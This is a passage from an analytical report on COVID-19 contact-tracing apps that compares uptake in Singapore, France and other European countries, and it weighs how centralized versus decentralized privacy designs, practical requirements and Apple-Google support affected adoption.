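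Balakrishnan later said that a member of the public had raised the issue with him in late October, and that his staff then told him the code applied to the data. Ministers spent the following weeks debating whether to exempt the data. Roughly a million people joined between the end of October and the disclosure, while the privacy statement still contained the old promise. Singh reported that some Singaporeans suspected the government of holding back the news until uptake reached 70%. Balakrishnan replied that he had always intended to correct the record in parliament, and that he had begun his review about a month before the MP submitted the question.

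Parliament passed a law on 2 February that limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious offense: those involving weapons or explosives, terrorism, killing or life-threatening injury, drug crimes that carry the death penalty, dangerous escapes from custody, kidnapping, and serious sexual assault. Officials who misuse the data can be fined up to S$20,000, jailed for up to two years, or both, according to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). The government cannot extend the list by ministerial order, and it must delete the data once a minister decides the systems are no longer needed (Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, 2021).

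The law protected users' data less than the government had promised but more than before, when the police could demand the data for any criminal investigation. Singh's Workers' Party supported the law because of this improvement. The smaller Progress Singapore Party opposed it and urged the government to keep its original promise (Fan 2021, *'Trust was broken', PSP opposes TraceTogether Bill*).

### Who left and who joined

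In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data, while more than 390,000 joined TraceTogether, according to Mothership. Balakrishnan concluded that Singaporeans knew he had misspoken but still trusted the system and the police. By 26 February, about 4.7 million residents had joined (Nation Thailand 2021, *Contact tracing process shortened with almost 90% of Singapore residents using TraceTogether*). By 30 April the total was 4,923,054, and only 1,155 people had asked to leave (Balakrishnan 2021, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*).

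| Date | Enrollment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2020 | 1.5 million downloads | Balakrishnan |
| 29 October 2020 | Almost 3 million people | MOH |
| 13 December 2020 | About 65% of residents | gov.sg |
| 5 January 2021, the day after the disclosure | 78% | Balakrishnan |
| 1 February 2021 | More than 80% | MDDI |
| 26 February 2021 | About 4.7 million, close to 90% | Nation Thailand |
| 30 April 2021 | 4,923,054, or 92% of people over six | Balakrishnan |

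Departures did not jump in January either. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people left TraceTogether. The average from January 2021 to April 2022 was 370 a month, or about 5,900 people in total (Teo 2022, *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme*).

Enrollment grew more slowly after the disclosure. It rose by 13 percentage points in the three weeks before the disclosure, while 390,000 people, about 7% of the population over six, joined in the month after. But growth would have slowed anyway, because fewer people were left to join and the reopening target had been met. These totals don't show how many more people would have joined if the government had kept its promise.

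The figures are weak evidence that people didn't care about privacy. Anyone who left in January would expect to have to rejoin within months, and the 390,000 may have joined because they expected the same requirement. Formally leaving also had little benefit, since someone who no longer trusted the program could switch off Bluetooth, pause the app or leave the token in a drawer, and the old records would be deleted within 25 days. A formal request meant contacting the government or handing in the token at a community centre, which may have deterred people who wanted the government to know less about them.

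The minister's reading is supported by the 390,000 people who signed up before the rule took effect. In January 2021, people could still check in at most places with a QR code or an identity card, so anyone angry about the disclosure could have waited.

### Trust before and after

In a November 2020 survey cited by CSIS, 68% of Singaporeans had quite high or very high confidence that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. Trust seems to have mattered for uptake, since an earlier survey summarised in *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* found that people with more confidence in the government were more likely to have downloaded the app.

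Huang and colleagues have the best evidence on what changed. They asked people for their main concerns about tracing technology and added up scores for how positive or negative each word was. The average was lowest in January 2021, just after the disclosure. In January and February, 16% of the phrases people used about data security referred to the Criminal Procedure Code. Reported use still kept rising, and in mid-February 93 of 99 older adults and 100 of 116 younger ones said they were currently using TraceTogether.

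The interviewers spoke to different people each month, all at one hospital, and some respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they didn't use a government program. The word scores are also crude. Still, respondents seem to have learned more about the app from the scandal. In 2020, most of the phrases respondents used about data security were false claims that TraceTogether tracked users' location. That share fell from 61% in December to 6% by February, perhaps because ministers had spent January explaining what the app recorded. If so, many people had joined believing that the app was more intrusive than it was.

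Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, surveyed 626 TraceTogether users in January and February 2021 and again in August, when most venues required it for entry. Users' average intention to keep using it if it became optional was 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who were one standard deviation more worried about privacy had intentions only 0.07 standard deviations lower. The same gap in perceived benefits went with a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. People who trusted the government were considerably less worried about privacy.

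This suggests that privacy concern had little effect on willingness to continue. But both surveys took place after the disclosure, so they can't show whether it reduced trust. The researchers also left out people who had never joined. In 2022 they interviewed 12 users, whose reactions to the disclosure varied. One woman said she felt betrayed, while a 56-year-old man said that he had nothing to hide and that only criminals should worry.

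### Enrolled but not traceable

The woman in those interviews who disliked the government knowing her movements had stayed in the program, but she preferred the token to the app because she could leave it at home. Three days after the disclosure, the newspaper TODAY reported that some users were limiting their use of the app or token, according to RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021). Singh told parliament that a few people had written online about using the app to enter a building and then switching Bluetooth off. He said many did this to save their battery, and asked whether the government could count them. Balakrishnan responded to such concerns by asking why anyone would deprive their family of protection.

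Chow, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore*, analysed health ministry records of 466,849 infections from a later period, August 2021 to February 2022. In 93.3% of cases, the infected person had a registered app or token, but only 52.2% of these people uploaded their data, so the ministry received contact records for about 49% of infections.

Uploading was the only step that remained voluntary, and nearly half of the users who reached it did not upload. Privacy may be part of the reason, but Chow and colleagues, several of whom worked for the government, suggest others. Health officers had mostly stopped phoning patients to encourage uploads, and vaccinated people were tired of the epidemic and less afraid of the virus. An upload could also lead to friends and colleagues being legally required to test before leaving home. Without upload rates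 from before January 2021, nobody can tell how much the disclosure contributed. The researchers thought most people kept Bluetooth on because they used the app or token so often to enter buildings, but did not measure this.

Although only 49% of infected people uploaded their records, the program probably reached a larger share of contacts than any voluntary app. If 93% of contacts also had a working device, those uploads would cover about 45% of contacts, compared with an estimated 8% to 13% in England and Wales. This comparison overstates Singapore's advantage because some devices were switched off and its automated system counted only people who had spent 60 unbroken minutes near an infected person, far longer than most European apps required.

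## France: one centralized design before and after new functions

France, like Singapore, kept a centralized app throughout the epidemic and later gave people a practical reason to have it. The government launched StopCovid on 2 June 2020 and relaunched it as TousAntiCovid ("everyone against Covid") on 22 October. In 2021 it added storage for the health pass, a certificate that people needed to enter cafés, museums and long-distance trains. The number of phones that had installed the app rose from under 3 million to nearly 50 million. The app used the same Bluetooth tracing protocol, ROBERT, the whole time, so something other than the tracing design must explain the rise.

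### ROBERT and its critics

Inria, France's national computer science institute, developed ROBERT with Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. ROBERT is a centralized design in which each phone regularly checks with the server whether its owner is at risk. An infected user's phone uploads the codes it received from other phones, but not its own.

The government's wish not to depend on Apple and Google had the support of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises it on digital policy. The council called digital sovereignty a basic condition of trust in StopCovid and recommended a single state app free of any suspicion of commercial interest. It expected people to trust an app that kept companies out, whereas privacy experts were predicting that people would trust one that kept data away from the state.

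Nadim, Weine and Lipp read the published source code and criticized the central server in *Why StopCOVID Fails as a Privacy-Preserving Design*. Each phone contacted the server at least once every 24 hours and revealed its IP address each time. They argued that someone who broke into the server for a single working day could match these addresses to the permanent pseudonyms of almost all users. An internet provider can usually link an IP address to a name. The three critics also noted that outsiders could not check whether the server ran the published code, and that the app sent data to Google through a test meant to block automated sign-ups, despite the talk of sovereignty.

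The Paris bar council advised lawyers not to install the app, according to *Coronavirus Covid-19 et application StopCovid* by the law firm Soulier Avocats. The Star's *Covid-19* (2020) reported worries about surveillance even in President Macron's own party.

The data protection regulator, the CNIL, was more favourable. Its first opinion, *Deliberation N°. 2020-046 of April 24, 2020* (2020), treated a list of the people someone has been near as a serious intrusion that only the protection of health could justify. It accepted the project on condition that the government had good reason to think the app would help, secured the server to a very high standard, and kept use voluntary, so that nobody who refused lost access to tests, transport or other services. The regulator thought voluntary use and openness about how the app worked would be decisive for adoption.

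A month later, in *Deliberation N° 2020-056 from 25 May 2020* (2020), the CNIL found the intrusion proportionate to the expected benefit. It approved of ROBERT's rule that the server should hold pseudonyms of exposed people rather than infected people, and asked the government to evaluate the app regularly. Nadim and colleagues objected that ROBERT's developers were presenting the first opinion as a general endorsement. Their objection was reasonable, because the CNIL had judged whether the project could be lawful and had not compared it with a decentralized app. Still, StopCovid passed the same kind of proportionality test that Norway's first app failed, largely because StopCovid collected no locations and uploaded contacts only after a positive test.

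### Four months with nothing but tracing

People had activated StopCovid 1.8 million times by 22 June. *Rapport d’activité TousAntiCovid* (2022), the first official evaluation, by the health ministry's Direction générale de la santé, gives a total of 2.8 million on 21 October, about 4% of the population. In a French survey before the launch, about half of the respondents were not reluctant to download the app. That share was about twelve times the share who activated it, whereas in Britain the share willing to install an app was about three times the share who used one.

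Hardly anyone adopted StopCovid, a centralized app that experts had publicly criticized, which seems to fit the 2020 claim that privacy-preserving design increases adoption. But the app also came out in early June, when the first wave had passed and few people felt they needed warnings.

The lull in infections can't fully explain StopCovid's low uptake. Germany launched its decentralized app during the same lull, two weeks after StopCovid, and by the end of August more than a third of German online respondents reported downloading it. French infections began to climb again in late summer, yet StopCovid gained only about a million activations in the four months after 22 June.

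The central server can't be the whole explanation either. Norway's first app collected far more data but still reached 28% of the population in two weeks, and Singapore's reached about a quarter while it was voluntary. Both launched in the first months of the epidemic, and Norway's prime minister pressed people to install the app.

StopCovid had much weaker support. Prime Minister Jean Castex said publicly that he had not downloaded it, and the health and digital ministers had done most of the promotion, according to *Health Care Students’ Knowledge of and Attitudes, Beliefs, and Practices*, a study of French students' views of the app. *Positioning Digital Tracing Applications in the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic* lists other weaknesses. The app offered no information about prevention, did not run on older smartphones and had trouble with Bluetooth, partly because it did not use Apple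 and Google's system. The study also lists fear of insufficient privacy, but it does not show how much each weakness mattered.

In its first four months, a centralized app with no other function, lukewarm promotion and technical faults did very badly in a quiet summer, but this doesn't show how a decentralized French app would have done under the same conditions. The relaunch is better evidence about the effect of the centralized server, because it left the tracing protocol unchanged.

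### What each rise followed

The official evaluation counts registrations and phones separately. A registration happens when someone first activates tracing, which creates an anonymous account on the server. The phone figure is the number of phones that downloaded the app, as counted by Apple's and Google's stores. Both figures count some people twice.

| Date | Registrations | Phones or downloads | What had changed |
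|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2020 | 1.8 million | | Launch on 2 June |
| 21 October 2020 | 2.8 million | About 2.4 million | No new functions |
| 1 November 2020 | About 6.8 million | | Relaunch, second wave, lockdown |
| Early December 2020 | 10 million | | Travel certificates, text-message campaign |
| March 2021 | | 13.6 million | Travel certificates withdrawn in mid-December |
| July 2021 | | 25 million | Health pass for large events |
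| 30 November 2021 | 36.9 million | 46.8 million | Health pass for smaller events, then without a minimum size |
| 1 January 2022 | 39.4 million | 49.9 million | Omicron wave |

The October 2020 download figure comes from The Connexion's *Too many users impact launch of new French Covid app* (2020), the July 2021 figure from *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, and the March figure from the study that lists StopCovid's weaknesses.

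TousAntiCovid gained 4 million registrations in its first 11 days, more than StopCovid had gained in four and a half months. So many people tried to download it on the first evening that the service slowed down. President Macron announced the new app himself, and the government began recommending it alongside masks and distancing. The app now also showed local infection figures, health advice and test centres.

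In November the government added a generator for the certificates that people had to carry when they left home during lockdown. The evaluation links this to the highest daily total of the period, nearly 900,000 registrations on 1 November. The other 3 million or so registrations came earlier, so they must have had other causes, such as the second wave, the promotion and the new information pages, none of which made the app more private. These three came at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

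The 10 million registrations in early December were still only about 15% of the population, and privacy critics could reply that a more private app might have done better in the same emergency. The French figures don't rule this out, but they do show that the central server was not what had kept the 7 million additional users away from StopCovid.

The health pass raised uptake much further. After the government announced that people would need one at events of 1,000 or more from 9 June 2021, the app gained 1.4 million registrations in ten days. On 12 July, Macron announced that the pass would extend to events of 50 or more, and the app gained another 2.6 million registrations by the time the rule took effect on 21 July. As the pass became necessary in more places, the number of phones that had recently run or opened the app almost doubled between July and the end of November. It was about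 15 million at the end of June and about 34 million at the end of November.

People could use the pass without the app because venues also accepted it on paper, The Local reported in a survey of its readers. France therefore met the CNIL's condition that access to services must not depend on the app. In Singapore, by contrast, most people eventually needed TraceTogether to enter a mall. French users chose the app because it was easier than carrying paper.

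But that choice is weak evidence of what they thought of the central server, because phones stored the certificates locally and people could use the pass without registering for tracing. By the end of November 2021, there were about 10 million fewer registrations than phones with the app. Millions of people could therefore install the app without ever sending its central tracing server anything.

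### Installed but not tracing

Schultz, Touzani and colleagues (2022), in *From contact tracing to COVID-19 pass holder*, surveyed 2,022 French adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex, occupation and area. Of these, 55.5% used TousAntiCovid and 41.0% had never downloaded it. Only 23.3% of respondents used it for Bluetooth tracing, while 32.2% used it just to store their pass. Among unvaccinated people, 85% had never downloaded it. Many of them had no vaccination certificate to store, but some probably also distrusted the government.

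A later paper by some of the same researchers, Touzani, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Digital contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic in France*, dates that result to December 2021 and reports a survey of 1,000 adults from January 2021, before the pass existed. The comparison is striking:

| | January 2021 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Had never downloaded the app | 63.3% | 41.0% |
| Used it for Bluetooth tracing | 23.5% | 23.3% |

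The share who had never downloaded the app fell by 22 percentage points, while the share who traced contacts stayed the same. The two surveys used different samples, and some people could have started tracing while others stopped. Both surveys probably overstate use. In January, 37% of respondents said they had downloaded the app at some point, but the 13.6 million downloads by March equalled only about a quarter of French adults. Overstatement could explain the unchanged share only if it were much larger in one survey than in the other.

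Users also cited the health pass more often than contact tracing when the polling company Kantar surveyed 54,466 of them through the app in October 2021. The pass was the main reason for downloading the app for 36%, and contact tracing for 24%. When respondents named the two functions they used most, 86% included the pass and 13% included Bluetooth tracing. Tracing was named by 17% of those who had installed StopCovid in June 2020 and 9% of those who joined after April 2021. Because tracing runs in the background, people may not think of it as something they use. The respondents were also keener than the average user.

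The ministry could not check these answers against its own data because the system, to protect users, kept no record of whether they had Bluetooth on. Bonsall and Kendall had expected operators of a central server to be able to monitor how well the warnings worked, but the French operators could not count the people taking part. The government only began collecting usage statistics in June 2021, a year after launch, and published its first evaluation that December.

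Reporting was also low, with users entering about 5% of France's positive tests in the app in late 2020. On 16 December the ministry added a direct link from the national test-results site, and the average share of positive tests entered rose from 7% to 11%. It reached 20% in December 2021. If 23% of people were using the app for tracing then, it covered roughly 5% of contacts (20% × 23%). That would be slightly less than the estimate for Ireland and well below the 8% to 13% for England and Wales, even though the number of French phones with the app equalled about three-quarters of the population.

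### Privacy among the reasons for refusing

In January 2021, Touzani and colleagues asked people who had never downloaded the app why they hadn't. Of these, 51.5% doubted it was useful, 40.6% feared misuse of their personal data and 15.5% had no smartphone. The people in this group who feared misuse made up about a quarter of all respondents. Among people who had installed the app but then deleted it or switched Bluetooth off, 48.3% complained about battery drain and 26.5% feared misuse of their data.

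If a decentralized app had won over even half of this quarter of adults, the number of people tracing would have risen by about 50%. But in Germany, which had a decentralized app, between 25% and 50% of non-users in the spring of 2021 still cited surveillance or data privacy as a reason for not using it. The German pollsters offered different answer choices, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that decentralization removed privacy from people's reasons for refusing.

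Users and non-users differed more in their trust in politicians. Among French respondents who trusted their political representatives, 42% used the app for tracing, compared with 20% of those who did not trust them. Only 15% of respondents trusted them. After the researchers adjusted for age, money troubles and worry about the epidemic, the odds of never having downloaded the app, rather than using it for tracing, were three times as high among people who distrusted politicians. These odds were also about 60% higher among people with money troubles. Touzani and colleagues suggest that people with little money may have had older phones with weak batteries, and may have feared losing income if a warning kept them at home.

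The government stopped requiring the pass in most places on 14 March 2022. In the last three months of 2021, the app had sent more than one warning for every infection that users reported. By mid-September 2022 it was sending about one for every ten, according to the Direction générale de la santé's *Rapport d’activité TousAntiCovid* (2023). The ministry doesn't explain the drop, but it is what one would expect if fewer phones near an infected user still had tracing switched on. In the week to 25 January 2023, when the government began shutting down Bluetooth tracing, the app sent an average of 36 warnings a day. By then, people had downloaded it on 62.9 million phones.

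## Country figures and the part played by Apple and Google

France was one of the few European countries that kept a central server, so comparing its uptake with its neighbors' seems to directly test the 2020 claim. Cullen International, a firm that tracks European regulation, compared 14 countries in November 2020. In 11 of them, people had downloaded tracing apps more than 69 million times, equal to 16.6% of the population. Ireland (40.2%), the UK (28.3%) and Germany (26.3%) had the highest rates, and all three used decentralized apps. Only France and Bulgaria stored data centrally.

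### Uptake by country and date

The table gives downloads as a share of the whole population. The November figures are from Cullen International, and most of the September ones are from Medical Xpress (2020). The December figures, for 21 European apps, were collected by Kahnbach, Lehr and colleagues in *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* (2021). The figures for early 2021, and the September ones for Hungary and Bulgaria, are from *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps in the EU* (2021), a survey by the human rights group Liberties. The figures for Australia and Canada are from Seto, Challa and Ware's *Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2021).

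| Country | Design | Sept 2020 | Nov 2020 | Dec 2020 | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Decentralized | About a third | | 51% | 45% |
| Ireland | Decentralized | About a third | 40.2% | 45% | 49% |
| Denmark | Decentralized | | | | 38% |
| England and Wales | Decentralized | | 28.3% (whole UK) | 36% | 37% |
| Switzerland | Decentralized | | | 33% | |
| Germany | Decentralized | 22% | 26.3% | 29% | 31% |
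| Netherlands | Decentralized | | | 25% | 26% |
| Italy | Decentralized | | | 17% | 17% |
| Canada | Decentralized | | | About 15% | |
| Spain | Decentralized | | | 14% | |
| Poland | Decentralized | | | 4% | |
| Croatia | Decentralized | | | 2% | 2% |
| Australia | Centralized | 22% (July) | | | |
| France | Centralized | 4% | | 17% | 20% |
| Hungary | Centralized | Under 1% | | | |
| Bulgaria | Centralized | Under 1% | | | |
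| Iceland | Neither | | | 40% | |

Iceland's app fits neither design. According to Medical Xpress (2020), it could trace a person's movements after a confirmed or suspected infection, which other European apps did not do.

Small differences in this table mean little. Finland's share drops from 51% to 45%, although a running total of downloads can't fall. For Ireland in December 2020, Kahnbach and colleagues give 2.2 million downloads (45% of the population), while Blasimme and colleagues give 2.7 million (55%). That ten-point gap is nearly twice the effect of decentralized storage that Zhang and colleagues measured in their American survey.

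Countries rank differently by active users than by downloads. Early in 2021, Ireland had 1.3 million active users, or 27% of the population, according to Liberties. Germany had 28%, as did England and Wales, though both had far fewer downloads per head than Ireland. Finland had the highest share, at 42%. In Portugal, only about 40% of the people who had downloaded the app were still using it. Countries may have counted active users in different ways, so these figures are rough too.

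### The gap between designs and the spread within one

Uptake of the 19 decentralized apps in Kahnbach and colleagues' sample ranged from 2% to 51% in December 2020. The average was 22%, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 13 percentage points. Uptake of the French app was five points below the average. Nine decentralized apps had higher uptake than the French app, nine had lower, and Estonia's had the same.

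In September, adoption was 4% in France and 22% in Germany, whose app was decentralized. France then gained 13 points in three months with the same central server, so decentralization may not explain the September gap.

Adding Hungary and Bulgaria lowers average uptake for centralized apps to about 6% across three countries, 16 points below the decentralized average. But Liberties attributes Hungary's low uptake to the government barely advertising the app. Bulgaria's app used location data to map likely infections and did not warn individual contacts, according to the European Data Journalism Network's *EU Track and Trace*. Blasimme and colleagues left it out of their count of centralized tracing apps. Croatia's uptake was almost as low as Hungary's and Bulgaria's, even though its app used the Exposure Notification system and asked for no registration or personal data.

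Finland and Croatia used the same Apple and Google tool, but their uptake differed by 49 points. Whatever privacy adds to uptake, a country with a decentralized app could rank almost anywhere in the table. In mid-December 2020, Slovenia's government made the app compulsory for anyone crossing a municipal border. It withdrew the rule after protests, but downloads still rose from about 297,000 to 372,000 by February. Downloads also rose in response to a practical need in Singapore and France, on a larger scale.

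Outside Europe, Australia's centralized app reached 22% by July 2020, a share Germany reached in September. A nine-country comparison published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, put 2020 uptake at 26.6% in Australia, 26.3% in Ireland, 21.7% in Germany, 16.2% in Italy and 3.3% in France (reported in Euronews, 2021). Australia and France, the highest and lowest of these five, both had centralized apps.

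### What researchers compared across countries

Kahnbach and colleagues wanted to know whether better apps attracted more users. Four raters scored each of the 21 apps from 1 to 5 for how engaging, functional, attractive and informative it was. The researchers then fitted a straight line to scores and uptake:

$$\text{uptake (\%)} = -55.7 + 19.8 \times \text{score}$$

Each extra point on the scale is associated with about 20 percentage points more uptake. The researchers estimated that an app with a perfect score would reach 44%, although no app had scored above 4.42. The relationship is weak. Quality accounts for about 12% of the variation in uptake, and chance alone would produce a slope this steep roughly one time in seven. Iceland's app had the lowest score, 3.53, and a predicted uptake of 14%, but it reached 40%, partly because the authorities encouraged tourists to install it.

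The regressions don't include the tracing design, and could hardly have measured its effect, since France's was the only clearly centralized app in the sample. The most useful result is that the apps differed most in how engaging they were, and less in how well they functioned or informed users. Raters gave credit for extras such as symptom checkers and local infection figures, the kind of functions the French government added when it relaunched its app.

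Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Country- and app-level factors affecting the adoption and evaluation*, compared 267 COVID-19 apps from around the world, 114 of which traced contacts. After adjusting for population, wealth and release date, they found that contact-tracing apps had about 4.5 times as many installations as the others, and that government apps had about 8 times as many as non-government apps. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere from 2 to 10 times.

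People therefore installed tracing apps more often than COVID-19 apps that only gave information, although tracing requires more personal data. That fits the French and Singaporean evidence that usefulness matters, but Wu and colleagues did not record where each app stored its data, so they could not compare the two designs. They also found no clear sign that people in democracies, who tend to worry more about state surveillance, installed fewer apps. Their installation counts come only from Google's store, because Apple doesn't publish them, so they leave out iPhones, on which the two designs differed most in how well they worked.

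Researchers have also misclassified apps. Seto and colleagues argue that decentralized storage may inspire more trust and so raise uptake, but their table lists the German and British apps as centralized. It also puts German uptake at 1.4% in July 2020, although people had already downloaded the app 6.5 million times on its first day, equal to 8% of the population. White and van Basshuysen (2021) make the opposite mistake in *Privacy versus Public Health?*, naming Australia and Singapore among the countries that gave up a centralized design. Both kept one, and *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19 Pandemic* lists both as centralized. Because there are so few centralized apps to compare, one or two such errors can reverse a result.

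The economists' study of nine countries concluded that most citizens seemed unwilling to share data for the public good, although they let internet companies control it. Uptake totals can't support that conclusion, because they don't show why people didn't download the apps. Vice reported that in a survey of 800 Italians who had chosen not to download their national app, nearly half said they thought it was ineffective.

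### How many infections users reported

By July 2022, people had downloaded Europe's apps more than 206 million times, according to the European Commission's *COVID-19 contact tracing and warning apps*. The European Data Journalism Network counted only 1.82 million infections that EU users had reported through the apps by November 2021, about 5% of confirmed cases in the countries with data.

Multiplying the share of infections reported by the share of people with the app gives a rough estimate of how many contacts each system reached:

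| Country | Infections reported in the app | Downloads per head, early 2021 | Contacts reached, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 26% | 38% | 10% |
| Finland | 16% | 45% | 7% |
| Germany | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Netherlands | 10% | 26% | 3% |

Finland had more downloads per head than Denmark but probably reached fewer contacts. These figures are somewhat too high because they count every download as an active user, and they combine reports up to November 2021 with downloads from months earlier.

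Whether infected users reported a positive test in the app depended partly on how much work it took. In late 2020, according to Blasimme and colleagues, German users could scan a code linked to the test result, and Scottish users received a code by text message. Infected users in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands had to arrange the upload with the health authority by phone. According to the European Data Journalism Network, infected users often did not get the code they needed. Croatian health workers had issued more than 7,000 codes by February 2021, and people had entered 56. About 2% of Croatians had the app, so one would expect roughly 140 entries.

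Germany's lead over other countries later grew. A European gateway server let the national apps exchange the codes of infected users, so the German app could warn a user about a contact in Italy. By May 2022, 83% of the data on the gateway came from Germany, according to EU auditors quoted by Medical Xpress (2023). Some countries had already disconnected by then. France never joined, so users of its centralized app did not get these cross-border warnings.

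The cryptographer Serge Vaudenay argued that decentralization opened new attacks, and he expected it to discourage reporting. Infected users of a decentralized app publish codes that a determined neighbor could recognise, so privacy-conscious people might not report a positive test, as *Without a trace* (White and van Basshuysen, 2021) recounts. The reporting figures neither confirm nor refute this. Users in England and Wales reported more than a third of positive tests through a decentralized app, far above the French share, but Norwegians reported about 3% through another one.

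### Why the working apps were also the private ones

Singapore found that iPhones restrict Bluetooth for apps that aren't open on the screen, so a tracing app can miss contacts while the phone is in someone's pocket. The Exposure Notification system avoided this because it was part of the phone's own software. It also gave developers tools for detecting contacts accurately.

Apple and Google announced that they would support only governments with decentralized apps, according to White and van Basshuysen. A government could still publish an app that used a central server, but it had to solve the iPhone problem without the companies' help. 28DIGITAL, a European technology organisation, judged that the two companies' dominance made it inevitable that most countries would build on their system. Esther Rodriguez Villegas, a professor at Imperial College London who was developing her own app, told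 Vice that Apple would accept only one government-backed app per country. People in each country could therefore install the official app or none, but could not choose between official centralized and decentralized apps.

Suppose half of a country's phones are iPhones and a centralized app does not work on them. If 30% of people install it, only 15% carry a working app, and both people have one in about 2% of encounters (0.15 × 0.15). At the same uptake, a decentralized app that works on every phone covers 9% of encounters. The centralized app would need 60% uptake to match that. This example exaggerates the difference, because a centralized app did work on an iPhone while it was open, but users rarely keep a tracing app open all day.

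Poor performance can also lower uptake. Users may delete an app that drains their battery or never warns anyone, and ministers are less likely to promote one that doesn't work. When a decentralized app has more users than a centralized one, comparing countries therefore can't show whether people preferred it for its privacy or because it worked better.

To separate the effect of privacy-preserving design from the effect of working well on iPhones, a researcher would need a centralized app that worked well on iPhones or a decentralized app that didn't. Iceland and Singapore come close to the first case. Iceland's app relied on location data, and Singapore gave out Bluetooth tokens that did not need a phone. Both systems were more intrusive than the Exposure Notification system, and both had more enrolled users per head than most decentralized apps. But tourists added to Iceland's total, and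 Singaporeans expected to need TraceTogether to enter shops and offices.

Australia's experience suggests that a contact-tracing app can launch successfully even if it performs poorly. More than a fifth of Australians had downloaded the app by July 2020, but by mid-2021 it had found only 17 contacts whom human tracers had missed, according to AlgorithmWatch. Most people who installed it had decided to do so before anyone could know how poorly it would perform.

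### How Germany and Britain changed course

*On the ethics of corona apps* describes how the German government abandoned two plans more intrusive than the app it eventually released. A draft law of 20 March 2020 would have let health authorities find contacts by analysing the location data of people's phones, as South Korea did. After heavy public criticism, the government deleted that passage and planned a voluntary Bluetooth app with a central server instead. Several data protection groups then criticised the central server in an open letter, and the government dropped it too.

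Germany never released the centralized version of its app, so its download figures can't show how dropping that version affected uptake. The change ended the dispute with the privacy groups before the launch and gave the developers access to Apple and Google's Exposure Notification system, either of which could have raised uptake.

Britain kept to a centralized design for longer. NHSX began building a centralized app in April 2020, and the government tested it on the Isle of Wight in May. The app could not identify contacts accurately enough, which White and van Basshuysen attribute to the lack of support from Apple and Google rather than to the central server. The government abandoned it on 18 June after missing several promised launch dates, according to the New Statesman. The decentralized NHS COVID-19 app came out 14 weeks later, on 24 September.

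People had downloaded the new app 20.7 million times by mid-December, equal to about 35% of the population of England and Wales. But it also had functions that apps in other countries often lacked. Users could check their symptoms, order a test and receive the result, see the level of risk in their area, scan a code at a pub to get warnings about the venue, and follow a countdown while isolating. Any of these functions could explain the app's success, as could its launch while infections were rising.

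British survey answers make it unlikely that users had been waiting for decentralized storage. In May 2020, respondents to a survey by Horvath and colleagues preferred storing data in an NHS database to storing it on their own phones. The government then adopted storage on phones because it could not make the centralized system work, and its app had one of the highest uptakes in Europe.

Privacy-preserving design probably increased adoption in Britain, because Apple and Google required it for access to their Exposure Notification system. Without that access, the government might have released a faulty app or none. If the two companies had also opened the system to centralized apps, decentralization would have had no technical advantage and could have increased adoption only through users' own preferences.

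Regulators and experts could have a similar effect. Norway's regulator halted the country's first app, and in May 2020 Lithuania's regulator suspended a location-tracking app meant for people in isolation. Governments that satisfy their regulators avoid this, and privacy experts may even recommend an app they have no reason to attack. But approval alone does not attract users. Finland's regulator found no significant security risks in the country's app, which 45% of the population had downloaded by February 2021. Croatia's regulator also took part in assessing its country's app, but only 2% of people downloaded it.

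### Whether decentralization cost public health more than it gained

White and van Basshuysen argue that European governments gave up a better way of fighting the epidemic to prevent a risk that decentralized apps also carry. Like Bonsall and Kendall of the Oxford team, they want an app to send warnings as soon as a user reports symptoms, without waiting for a test. In one model they cite, a half-day delay in tracing could determine whether the epidemic came under control.

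Such an app would also send many people into quarantine because of someone else's cold or a malicious report. White and van Basshuysen's solution requires a central server that uses permanent pseudonyms to follow the contacts of someone who reported symptoms. If several contacts also fall ill, the report was probably correct. If none do, it was probably a false alarm, and the server can release them from quarantine even if nobody has had a test. A decentralized system can't do this, because its server has no record of who met whom.

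On privacy, they compare a decentralized app to a fireproof building and a centralized one to a building with sprinklers. The fireproof building should be safer because it removes the danger, while sprinklers can fail. But they argue that decentralized apps don't remove the danger to privacy, since other users can identify infected people. They define a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Exposing a whole nation's contacts would be worse than exposing a few infected users, but they consider it much less likely, because it would probably take a malicious government. They conclude that the centralized app is better overall, since its privacy risks aren't clearly greater and it could save more lives.

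White and van Basshuysen concede that nobody had run the system they propose. France had a central server but still required a positive test before users could send warnings. The comparison is therefore between an app that governments released and one that existed only in models. *Without a trace* also attributes the failure of the first British app to technical problems, so the realistic alternative in June 2020 was a centralized app that performed poorly on iPhones.

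It is also doubtful that a server could recognise false alarms in this way. In England and Wales, the app warned an average of 4.4 contacts for each user who reported an infection, according to AlgorithmWatch, and Fraser's team estimated that about 6% of the people it warned were infected. If infections among contacts are independent, the chance that someone who really has the virus infected none of these contacts is

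$$(1-0.06)^{4.4} \approx 0.76$$

About three-quarters of genuine cases would look like false alarms, even if every infected contact reported it. If 30% of contacts caught the virus, the share would drop to 21%, but Gallwitz thought even 6% was too high an estimate of the infection rate. The server would also have to wait several days for contacts to develop symptoms, and a test result would usually have arrived by then. A server that combined information from longer chains of infection might do better, but only if many more people used the app.

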